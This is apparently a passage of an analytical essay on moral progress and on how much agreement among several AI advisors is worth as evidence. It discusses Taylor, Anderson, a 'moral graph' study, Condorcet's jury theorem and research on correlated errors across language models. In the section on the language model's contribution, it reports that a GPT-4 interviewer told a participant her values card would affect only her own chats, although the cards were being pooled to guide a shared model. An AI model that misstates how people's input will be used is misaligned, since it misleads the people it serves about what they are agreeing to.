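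Taylor thinks we can sometimes compare two positions without criteria by examining the move from one to the other. He takes an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing keeps moving unless something pushes it, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball flies on after leaving the cannon. From Galileo onwards, physicists assumed that motion continues by itself, which let them explain both the cannonball's flight and why the Aristotelians never found what was pushing it. We can tell a convincing story in which someone gains understanding by moving from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's, but not by moving back.

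Taylor's most direct argument is that we know a step is a gain because of the kind of step it is, one that removes a contradiction, clears up a confusion, or takes account of something relevant that the person had ignored. One of his examples is Pete, who screams at his parents and is arrogant towards his younger siblings. He feels cheated because he half-consciously believes the family owes more to its eldest child. Once he recognises this belief for what it is, he can't accept it. His views about what family members owe each other change, and he is confident that he has grown.

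Pete's confidence doesn't show that he is right. The woman whom a political movement groomed to despise her neighbours was just as confident that she had outgrown a shallow kind of kindness. Pete's case is stronger because he would never have openly endorsed the belief, even while acting on it. A boy raised in a family that openly favours the eldest could put the same belief into words and keep it. So what counts as an error depends partly on what the person already accepts. Taylor acknowledges this and concedes that reason may not settle some disputes, especially between very different cultures.

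He also claims only that the new position is better than the old one, since a later one might be better than both. Even that claim can be too strong. If the waiter who listed the soup twice also forgot an equally expensive dessert, the total was right before the correction and wrong after it. Likewise, the man who turned against free language classes when he learned that they helped immigrants settle had lost a false belief, but his values had hardly improved.

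### Anderson on bias and abolition

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) asks how we can tell whether a society has made moral progress without assuming that our present views are right. She answers that we should evaluate the process of change. If people changed their norms by learning or discovering something, we have reason to think the result is progress. She says people can do this by reducing bias or by carrying out experiments in living, in which they try a new arrangement and see how it works.

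Her main case is the abolition of slavery. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes a lecture in which she discusses John Newton, a deeply religious slave trader who had no scruples about his work. He came to regard it with horror only later in life, when British abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. Anderson (2015), writing on American abolitionism, traces moral biases to social power and hierarchy, and concludes that arguments such as the Golden Rule did little to overcome them. The honest advisor used a similar argument when it asked a man how he would judge the same conduct in his cousins. The argument worked in that example, but this history suggests that such arguments often fail.

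We can identify a bias of this kind without first deciding that slavery is wrong. Slaveholders profited from slavery and had the power to ignore the people who suffered from it, so they would probably have approved of it whether or not it was wrong. Their approval was therefore almost no evidence that it was acceptable. But an opinion isn't false just because it is biased. Surgeons earn money by operating, yet they are often right that a patient needs an operation.

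The historian Christopher Brown gives a less reassuring account of abolition. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, he points out that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, and enslaved people periodically attacked it, but only the British movement of the 1700s grew into a lasting, successful campaign. He infers that abolition was not inevitable. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he attributes the movement's timing to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath.

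If people usually saw that slavery was wrong once they thought about it, we would expect more than one abolitionist movement. Brown's history is evidence against that optimistic view. It doesn't show that the abolitionists were mistaken, because an accident can lead someone to notice a real error. Anderson's account could also explain why such movements were rare, since the people with the most power to end slavery often gained from it.

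### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to measure which changes in values people regard as gains. They recruited 500 people representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions and said how ChatGPT should respond to it. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent who wants a ten-year-old to do his homework, and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

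A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed the participants. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask about a choice they had made, or about a person they admired and what that person would pay attention to. It then wrote a "values card", a title and a short list of things to look for when choosing. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, includes moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. The researchers merged cards that expressed the same value, which left 85 values.

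The researchers call one value wiser than another in a particular context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other there. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with other things that matter. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. In one, someone who has relied on discipline feels exhausted, becomes absorbed in astronomy after talking to a friend, and decides that curiosity is a better way to achieve things. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context.

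The resulting moral graph has 100 arrows. The researchers ranked its values using PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly, so a value judged wiser than a popular one also benefits from the popular one's support. "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often in interviews with people who had had or considered an abortion, rose to the top of this ranking as more participants took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the graph can be used to find expertise. But an opponent of abortion may deny that having considered one makes someone an expert on whether it is right.

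The graph had only one small cycle, in which the arrows lead back to where they started. The researchers showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% said their value's position was fair. Elsewhere, the researchers describe this as people endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own. That goes too far, because people can accept a result as fair, such as the result of an election, and still believe it is wrong.

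### How much the language model contributed

In the interview that the researchers publish in full, a participant begins by calling abortion murder. The chatbot turns her answers into a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objects that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replies that the card would affect only ChatGPT's conversations with her, although the researchers were combining everyone's cards into one graph meant to guide a shared model. She finally accepts the card "only with fellow Christians", a restriction that the card does not include.

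The stories are a bigger problem. Before writing one, GPT-4 had to explain what both values were really about and what the person had clarified about the first. The instructions therefore assumed that there was something to clarify. It is easy to write a story in the other direction:

> I used to follow my curiosity. I took up six instruments and couldn't play a song on any of them. Then a friend persuaded me to practise one piece every morning. When I could finally play it, I realised that I had wanted to make music all along and had lacked the discipline.

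Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants, but they report no experiment with reversed stories. The near absence of cycles doesn't rule this out, because two values can get opposing arrows only if participants read stories arguing in both directions.

Researchers could randomly assign people to read either the first story or the reversed one. Suppose 70% of those who read the first story said the person had become wiser. If 65% of those who read the reversed story said the same, people would mostly be responding to the way GPT-4 tells such stories. If only 15% did, the values themselves would probably matter, provided both stories were equally well written.

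*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a more ambitious proposal by the same three researchers and a larger group, suggests that AI systems and institutions could recognise a new value only if it demonstrably improves on an earlier one, for example by correcting an error or omission. This is meant to help distinguish real progress, such as the rejection of slavery, from arbitrary change, and to guard against harmful drift. The researchers also imagine advisors that help users develop their moral views, but they leave open how to tell whether such an advisor is giving genuine moral help or subtly manipulating the user. They also warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to separate what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. That warning also applies to interviews like the one about abortion.

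### The reversal check

MacIntyre's comparison suggests a check that doesn't rely on how convincing a story is. We name the error that the change supposedly removed, then write the best story in which undoing the change removes an error. For each story, we look for evidence that doesn't come from the advisor or depend on the new values. The change passes if the error it supposedly removed was real and we find no error that undoing it would correct.

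Because Ana and Ben changed in opposite directions, each one's story is a first draft of the reverse story for the other:

| Kind of error | Ana's story | Ben's story |
|---|---|---|
| Something ignored | She never thought about people she would never meet. | He never noticed how much his mother needed him. |
| Contradiction | She believed that every child's life matters equally, but gave only to people nearby. | He believed in caring for people, but neglected everyone he knew. |
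| Confusion | She mistook familiarity for importance. | He mistook being impartial for being good. |

Neither story is clearly more convincing, so we have to check the details. Suppose Ana's old emails show that she had often considered overseas charities and decided against them. Then she hadn't ignored strangers, and the first part of her story is false. Suppose also that Ben's mother had been ill for a year and he hadn't known. Then the first part of his story is true, and his change has better support than hers. Different facts could reverse this result. The confusions are harder to check. Ana's old priorities were a confusion only if familiarity doesn't make people more important to her, and she and Ben disagree about that.

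Suppose that checking confirms the claimed error for 60 in 100 people whose values improved and 20 in 100 of the rest. If exactly one of Ana and Ben improved, and we confirm Ben's error but not Ana's, the likelihood ratio in favour of Ben is (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.2), or 6. From even odds, the probability that Ben is the one who improved rises to about 86%. If we confirm both errors, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. These rates are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones.

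If both errors were real and a common standard applies, at least one of Ana and Ben corrected a real error without ending up with better values. This can happen when a change removes one error and adds another. For example, Ana may have started to notice strangers but stopped noticing that her cousin can't pay his rent. Ben's story shows where to look for the added error.

The check gives a clearer result about meat. If Ana didn't know how pigs live on large farms, she was missing a relevant fact, and no one could call forgetting it a gain. Ben already knew about the farms, so an argument that his change was an improvement has to identify some other error.

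### Stories for bad changes

A fluent advisor can describe almost any change as the correction of an error, so the description alone is no evidence of improvement. The woman frightened by fabricated crime reports might say that she used to be naive and that the reports made her face facts she had been afraid to look at. Her account fails the check because what she took to be facts were false.

The groomed woman is harder to assess, because the movement told her that her kindness was shallow, and we can't look that up. Taylor notes that people who defend atrocities rarely reject the ban on murder. They claim instead that their victims aren't really human, have committed terrible crimes, or are a mortal danger. We can investigate such claims, which helps with some cases like hers. If her contempt depends on them, it probably won't survive the investigation. But if she has come to care less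 about outsiders without relying on such claims, there may be no error to find. Taylor accepts that reasoning can't move someone who rejects a basic moral premise without confusion or inner conflict.

### When people disagree about what counts as a bias

Calling Ana's loyalty to her family a bias, as her friend may do, doesn't show that she corrected a mistake. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, points out that a bias, in the neutral sense, is just an inclination. We condemn racism and other practices that privilege some people over others, but Antony argues that some biases are essential to human life, because people need sustained attention from particular other people to flourish.

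We can avoid this problem by looking for influences that both sides think should make no difference. Ana and Ben might agree, for example, that nobody should give more to a charity because its leaflet has a better photograph. If Ana's preference for the malaria charity disappears when both charities use plain leaflets, she has a bias by either side's standards. We can't use distance this way because they disagree about whether it matters.

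Another approach is to ask who has had no say. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that people are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can help design experiments in living and interpret the results. Ana's relatives could call her when they were short of money, but strangers abroad couldn't, and pigs can't speak for themselves. This gives her story some support, because she formed her old priorities without hearing from many of those they affected. But Ana could listen carefully to a stranger's case and still decide to help her sister first.

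## When agreement among several AI advisors is evidence

The checks so far have relied on Ana's own judgement, on one advisor's conduct, or on standards that she and Ben may dispute. Convergence, where advisors with different training or starting points reach the same moral view, seems to offer an outside check. If three witnesses who have never met give the police the same number plate, it is almost certainly right, because people who misread a plate rarely misread it in the same way.

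Wrong answers are more likely to match on a yes-or-no question than on one with many possible answers. Three people who answer by tossing coins will all agree one time in four. The strength of agreement as evidence therefore depends on how accurate the advisors are and how their errors are related.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, his theorem applies to a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. Every member must have the same chance of being right, above one half, and must be right or wrong independently of the others. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three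 is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%.

The correct answer can't depend on the vote itself. Whether anything could supply such an answer without moral facts is a further question.

### Three advisors who agree

Condorcet's theorem is about how often majorities are right, but Ana wants to know what to believe after she has seen the votes. Suppose she asks three advisors whether a stranger's hunger should count as much as a cousin's. Before asking, she thinks yes and no are equally likely to be correct. Each advisor is right about such questions 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and all three say yes.

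If the advisors err independently, all three say yes with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 when yes is correct and 0.3³ = 0.027 when no is correct. The likelihood ratio is about 12.7, which raises Ana's confidence from 50% to about 93%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the general formula. If *n* independent advisors agree, and each is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, they are right with probability 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>).

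Now suppose all three always copy the same source, which is right 70% of the time. The second and third answers add no evidence to the first, so Ana's confidence should be 70%.

In an intermediate case, the common source determines all three answers 80% of the time, and the advisors answer independently the other 20%. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.343, or about 0.629. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.027, or about 0.245. The ratio is less than 2.6, so even with this much independence, the advisors' agreement raises Ana's confidence only to 72%.

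| How the advisors answer | Chance that all are right | Chance that all are wrong | Confidence once they agree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independently | 0.343 | 0.027 | 93% |
| From a common source 80% of the time | 0.629 | 0.245 | 72% |
| Always from a common source | 0.700 | 0.300 | 70% |

Ana sees the same three answers in every case. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer, an error that no measure of agreement can detect.

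Asking more advisors doesn't solve the problem. If ten advisors with the same 80% dependence all agree, Ana's confidence should be about 70%, slightly lower than with three. Ten independent advisors who are each right 70% of the time would all agree only about 3% of the time, so when ten do agree, it is almost certainly because of their common source.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies a stronger version of this effect. In its example, a Roman pot is tested to find out whether it was made in Britain or Italy. Each test is wrong 30% of the time, but 1% of pots come from workshops whose methods make the test indicate Britain 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. Starting from even odds, confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five tests that all indicate Britain. It falls to about 62% after twenty, because such a long run of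 unanimous results suggests that the pot came from one of those workshops. Gunn and colleagues find a similar idea in the rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, that a defendant went free if all the judges voted to convict.

Some dissent can therefore be reassuring. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisors are each right 90% of the time, at least two will take each side on about 61% of questions, even though the majority is almost always right. If Ana's advisors never disagree about hard moral questions, she has reason to suspect they share a source. Constant agreement is less suspicious on easy questions.

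### Advisors who are usually wrong

Agreement counts against a view if the advisors are right less than half the time. If each of three advisors is right 40% of the time and they err independently, there is a 6.4% chance that all three are right and a 21.6% chance that all three are wrong. Their agreement should therefore lower Ana's confidence in their answer from 50% to about 23%. Advisors trained on the writings of a slaveholding society could be this unreliable when asked whether slavery is wrong.

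Ana may not know how accurate her advisors are on moral questions. If she thinks it equally likely that every advisor is right 70% of the time or that every advisor is right 30% of the time, the ratio is exactly 1 and their agreement is no evidence that they are right. For it to be evidence, she needs some reason to think they do better than chance on questions of this kind.

Franz Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions, that voters err independently and that each is right more often than wrong. Two AI advisors that have never had any contact may still make the same mistake because they learned from the same texts. If we consider how often they err given what those texts contain, their remaining errors might be independent. But the texts are misleading on some questions, and on those each advisor will probably be wrong more often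 than right.

Suppose the texts support the right answer on 80 of 100 moral questions, and each advisor is right 80% of the time on those questions but only 30% of the time on the other 20. Each advisor is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority of a very large panel, however, would almost always be right on the 80 questions and wrong on the 20, so as the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 80% rather than 100%.

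### The effective number of advisors

A standard formula estimates how many independent advisors a panel is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of advisors and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two of them, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If each advisor's errors have variance *v*, the average error of *n* independent advisors has variance *v*/*n*, while that of *n* correlated advisors has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The formula gives the effective number, which is how many independent advisors it would take for their average error to have the same variance as that of the *n* correlated advisors.

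In the example with a common source that decides 80% of the time, *r* is 0.8, so the three advisors are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15 independent advisors. Adding more advisors raises this number toward a limit of 1/*r*, which is 1.25 here. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models on a language task, which gives a limit of about 2.6.

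The formula assumes that the advisors' errors are about equally variable and that every pair is about equally correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that the effective number summarises lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Ana shouldn't rely on it to judge a unanimous verdict either. In the example with the common source, going from three advisors to ten raises the effective number from 1.15 to 1.22 but lowers the confidence she should have when they all agree.

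The pattern of errors matters as well as the average. Hossain and colleagues compared mistakes made by most of a panel with mistakes confined to a smaller group of its members. When mistakes are confined to a smaller group, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

*r* describes errors, not answers, because two excellent advisors will often agree when both are usually right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) excludes that kind of agreement by measuring how often two models chose the same answer on questions that both got wrong. Nobody can do this directly for Ana's question, because identifying an error requires knowing the right answer. Researchers have to estimate *r* from questions with agreed answers, but advisors may be more or less independent on disputed ones.

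### Other reasons why advisors might agree

Suppose several advisors from different companies all side with strangers over family. Besides being right, they could agree for any of these reasons:

| Explanation | How it could produce the agreement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared texts | The advisors learned from the same books and websites, where arguments for helping strangers are common. | An advisor trained without those arguments reaches the same view. |
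| Similar human raters | Training rewarded answers that appealed to raters with similar backgrounds. | Training with very different raters leaves the view unchanged. |
| Training on one another's outputs | One advisor's answers became part of another's training data. | An advisor trained only on text from before chatbots reaches the same view. |
| Similar company rules | Each company instructs its advisor to treat all people impartially. | Versions without this instruction reach the same view. |
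| Persuasive but unsound arguments | Each advisor finds the same tempting argument and misses the same flaw. | The advisors reject arguments of the same form for conclusions that are plainly false. |

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that three companies' models made similar errors when forecasting events. He suggests shared texts, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as reasons, but his study can't separate these causes. He also found that human forecasters had erred in a similar pattern across topics before ChatGPT existed, and infers that the models inherited human biases. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only five topics. But if he is right, Ana can't treat human opinion and her advisors as independent checks on each other.

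The last explanation in the table doesn't require contact or shared training. When shown two equal lines, one ending in arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, many people independently judge the second to be longer. A moral argument might likewise persuade most minds that consider it, whether or not it is sound.

Ana herself can also be the common source of the advisors' agreement. If she asks every advisor whether it is selfish to favour her own relatives, the word "selfish" may bias all their answers the same way. She could ask some of them whether it is disloyal to favour strangers and see whether they still agree.

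Agreement can still be useful evidence when it comes from a common source. If two encyclopedias copy a town's population from the same accurate census, both are right, but a reader who consults both learns no more about the population than she would from the census alone.

### Agreement among traditions and moral theories

People drew conclusions from moral agreement long before AI advisors existed. Many traditions that developed far apart forbid killing members of one's own group and require some sharing. A moral realist may say that people in these traditions discovered the same truths.

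In *The Lure of the Peak*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2017) thinks instead that ethics began as a social technology. Early humans lived in small groups whose members cared too little about one another to live together easily, so they made rules, probably starting with rules about sharing and violence. Different societies tried different rules, and today's ethical practices descend from the most successful ones. On this account, traditions may agree because they faced the same problem, much as many peoples invented boats. Their agreement suggests that the rules work, but not that there was a moral truth to discover.

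*Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) describes the opposite argument, that culture or evolution explains persistent moral disagreement better than moral truths that people have yet to find. Ordinary disagreement isn't decisive, since people may have the facts wrong, be biased, or mean different things by the same words. Disagreement among those who have thought hardest about morality is more troubling for realists, at least those who think we can discover moral truths.

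This worried the philosopher Derek Parfit, who tried in *On What Matters* (2011) to show that the best versions of three major theories agree about which acts are wrong. His argument, as Baumann summarises it, has three steps:

1. A Kantian should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
2. Everyone has strong reason to want whatever is best from an impartial point of view, and no other reason decisively outweighs it. Everyone could therefore rationally will the principles that would make things go best, which are the principles of rule consequentialism.
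3. These are probably also the only principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which is the standard set by contractualism.

Parfit concluded that defenders of the three theories were "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

Ana and Ben could reasonably dispute the second step. If Ben has stronger reason to want his mother to be well than to want what is impartially best, he might not will the same principles as Parfit's Kantian. Ridge (2009), in *Climb every mountain?*, argues that the case for convergence is unsound, partly because it mishandles how rule consequentialism should account for different levels of acceptance of a moral code.

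Parfit's critics also doubt that the agreement is surprising enough to be evidence. Kitcher thinks they are largely justified in objecting that Parfit picked the parts of each tradition that resemble the others and ignored parts that would be much harder to reconcile. According to Baumann, defenders of all three theories have complained that Parfit misrepresents their view and gets agreement only by favoring another theory. Parfit is like a common source behind several advisors, because he chose all three versions. If he would have found versions that agree whether or not the shared conclusion was correct, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their agreement is not evidence for the conclusion.

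Baumann grants the convergence for the sake of argument but objects that even if the theories give the same verdict on every act, they give conflicting explanations. A consequentialist says an act is right because it leads to the best outcome, while a Kantian says it is right because everyone could will the principle behind it. Baumann compares this to rival scientific theories that fit all the same evidence, a situation some philosophers have used to argue against scientific realism.

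Advisors can agree on what Ana should do without supporting the same value, because a value is a standard she would apply to other decisions too. Suppose one advisor tells her to give to the malaria charity because it saves the most lives, another because she once promised to, and a third because the parish roof fund is badly run. Their different reasons make it less likely that one mistake explains the agreement, so the recommendation is better supported. But only the first advisor has given her a reason to count strangers equally in general, and the three might disagree about her next donation.

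Agreement among AI advisors would also do little to settle the debate about moral realism. If disagreement is evidence against realism, agreement must be at least slight evidence for it. But advisors that learned from the same texts would tend to agree whether or not there are moral facts, so their agreement would be very weak evidence.

### Making agreement more informative

Researchers can learn more from convergence by designing advisors and tests so that the other explanations for it predict different results. One way is to train advisors on different bodies of text, for example by keeping arguments for impartial giving out of one of them. But removing texts may also make an advisor less competent. Hossain and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with AI judges that chose the better of two answers. On one benchmark, adding five weaker models that anyone can download to six leading ones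 raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of three leading models from different companies was slightly more accurate than that of all eleven, at 93% compared with 92%.

Researchers could also give advisors opposed starting values. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an advisor trained to favour family switches to favouring strangers 30% of the time if that view is correct and 5% of the time if it isn't. An advisor trained to favour strangers still favours them 95% and 80% of the time in the same two cases. If both favour strangers, the first advisor's conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 6 and the second's has a ratio of about 1.2, so nearly all the evidence comes from the advisor that changed its position. Researchers would have to check that its starting values were firmly established, because a lightly retrained copy of the other advisor might revert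 to its earlier values.

The advisors should answer before they have any contact with one another, and none should have trained on another's outputs. Keeping them apart has a drawback, because discussion can correct mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deliberation makes group members' judgements depend on more of the same sources but usually makes each member more competent. Researchers could get both independence and correction by recording each advisor's answer before letting them debate. Agreement that appears only after the debate is weaker independent confirmation, though the arguments that produced it may be worth reading.

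Three advisors that guess at random will all agree on about five out of twenty yes-or-no questions, and someone who reports only those five can make them look impressive. Researchers should therefore state in advance which questions they will ask and what will count as agreement. They should also write down what each rival explanation for agreement predicts, for example by estimating which answer is most common in the training texts. If the advisors give that answer, their agreement is only weak evidence that it is correct.

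Agreement among advisors is more informative when their shared sources would lead us to expect a different answer. In the Roman pot example, the hidden fault makes the test indicate Britain. Five tests that all indicate Britain give about 95% confidence, but five that all indicate Italy give nearly 99%. With twenty unanimous tests, the figures are 62% and almost 100%. Similarly, if every company told its advisor to be impartial and the advisors all concluded that Ana should put her family first, the companies' instructions couldn't explain their agreement.

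But a surprising conclusion may also be less likely to be true in the first place. If Ana gives a view a 10% chance of being true before she asks, and three independent advisors who are each right 70% of the time all endorse it, her confidence should rise to about 59%.

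## How independent today's AI models are on moral questions

On questions with known answers, AI models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would produce. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Pairs matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

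Consulting models from different companies gave little protection against shared errors in the first set. A pair's match rate was only about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company. It was about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, so the models people have most reason to consult also erred most alike. In the second set, mostly models that anyone can download, a shared company or basic design mattered somewhat more. Models from different companies can still make nearly identical errors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

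### Forecasts and writing systems

Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the pairs and averaged 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of advisors, the three models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models.

The correlation between the models' errors probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All forecasters face the same outcomes, so their errors correlate even if their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the events happened, and several people picked their forecasts at random between 0 and 1. The variance of each person's errors would be 1/3, with 1/12 coming from the forecasts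 and 1/4 from the outcomes. Only the 1/4 is common to everyone, so the correlation between any two people's errors would be (1/4)/(1/3), or 0.75.

Real models forecast much better than that, so 0.75 isn't the right comparison for them, and 0 isn't either. Spiro compares his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people, but the difference may partly reflect different questions and measures. All three models also overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared error.

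In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems, such as whether a given script is written from right to left. Each model was right between 74% and 82% of the time. All four were wrong together on 172 questions, compared with the five or six expected if their errors were independent. In about four out of five of these cases, the models answered that a script had a feature it lacks, according to Fukui's database. He attributes the shared bias to the web text that all four companies draw on, which contains little writing from communities that empires suppressed.

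Of the 172 shared errors, 75 were on one question, whether people used the script for religion. Fukui acknowledges that well-informed historians could dispute the database's answers to that question, so the models may sometimes have been right. But the other 97 shared errors are still far more than we would expect if the models made errors independently.

### Whether difficulty explains the agreement

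The figure of five or six depends on the assumption that a model is equally likely to get any question wrong. Jo, Garg and Raghavan object to this kind of assumption in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). When some questions are easy and others hard, models tend to get the same questions right and wrong even if they have nothing else in common.

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, half of them easy and half hard. Each model is right 95% of the time on the easy half and 45% on the hard half, and within each half the models err independently. The last column shows how confident someone who started at even odds should be in an answer that all three give:

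| Questions | Chance that all are right | Chance that all are wrong | Confidence once they agree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy half | 0.857 | 0.0001 | over 99% |
| Hard half | 0.091 | 0.166 | 35% |
| Both halves together | 0.474 | 0.083 | 85% |
| Same overall accuracy, but all questions equally hard | 0.343 | 0.027 | 93% |

Each model is right 70% of the time overall. Someone who ignored differences in difficulty between questions would expect all three to agree on 37% of them, but they agree on 56%. Those differences produced all of the extra agreement, but it could look like a sign of shared training.

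Jo and colleagues reanalysed slightly different versions of Kim and colleagues' two sets of multiple-choice answers, this time allowing for the difficulty of the questions. The excess agreement shrank substantially. Some pairs of models that had appeared strongly correlated now appeared to agree slightly less than independent models would.

But errors attributed to difficulty can still come from a shared misconception. The researchers had no outside measure of difficulty, so they estimated it from the models' own answers. They also treated each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as hard to reject. If every model had learned the same popular myth, this method would classify the myth as a difficult question.

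Even if the models' errors cluster because some questions are hard, Ana should be less confident than she would be with independent advisors. If she doesn't know whether her question is easy or hard, three matching answers should make her 85% confident in the example, not 93%. If she knows that it is hard, they should make her doubt the answer. Jo and colleagues want to know whether models agree more than they should, given the questions, but Ana wants to know whether the answer is right. Errors that cluster on hard questions weaken the evidence she gets from agreement about as much as errors with any other common cause.

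### Models that all look alike

Comparing only similar models can hide the errors they share. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed unrelated, although the models probably share designs and training data. No other models were included that might have answered differently, so anything OpenAI's models all got wrong looked difficult. The correlation between their errors appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. The same thing happened with 40 versions of one type of statistical model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Comparing the leading AI assistants only with each other could therefore fail to reveal a blind spot they all share.

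Jo and colleagues also prove that a detailed enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For example, we can sort the questions given to three exact copies of one model into those the copies get right and those they get wrong. Once we know a question's group, we know how every copy does on it, so learning one copy's result gives no further information about the others. Within each group, the copies are therefore independent by the statistical definition. The general proof allows one group for every combination of right and wrong results, so three models need at most eight groups.

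Statistics alone therefore can't show how much agreement is suspicious, because researchers first have to decide which causes of agreement to treat as innocent. Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable baselines and including varied models. In the larger of their two sets, models clustered by maker and model family more than by skill in particular subjects, and the researchers conclude that some of the similarity in that set is real. For the smaller set, they can't tell whether the models are fairly independent or too alike for the method to work.

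### Why this is worse for moral questions

Moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have no shared reference data on how moral principles apply to cases, and that most tests of models' moral competence compare the models' answers with people's opinions. They propose that experts in several ethical traditions help to build this reference data. Researchers could then use it to check whether a model applies utilitarianism correctly, but not whether Ana should be a utilitarian.

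Counting how often models agree can't show whether their answers are right. Suppose ten models all say that it is wrong to humiliate a friend for fun, and that a stranger's hunger counts as much as a cousin's. Nearly everyone would say that the first question is easy and the models got it right. Ana's friend would say the same about the second, but Ben's priest would say that the models had all learned the same mistake. All ten models agree in both cases, so the count can't settle whether the friend or the priest is right.

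The correction for difficulty also fails on moral questions. A factual question counts as difficult if many models get it wrong, but for a moral question the closest thing we can observe is whether the models disagree. If every model had the same bias on a question, they would all agree and the question would look easy.

### How often models agree on moral questions

How often models agree depends heavily on which questions researchers ask. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on 500 short moral cases chosen partly for clarity. Pairs of these models gave the same verdict 91% of the time, compared with 88% for pairs of human annotators.

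Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied disputed cases instead. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. When the models answered separately, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 66% of the posts, and each agreed with Gemini 2.0 Flash on only 53% or 54%. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and the Reddit cases had five possible verdicts. Still, the figures suggest that models' high agreement on clear cases is weak evidence that they will agree on cases like Ana's.

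Some of the agreement on the Reddit posts may reflect only a general tendency to be lenient. In that comparison, GPT-4.1 decided that the poster wasn't at fault in 79% of cases, and Claude did in 56%. Even if their verdicts were unrelated, both would have cleared the same poster 44% of the time (0.79 × 0.56).

### Leaning the same way

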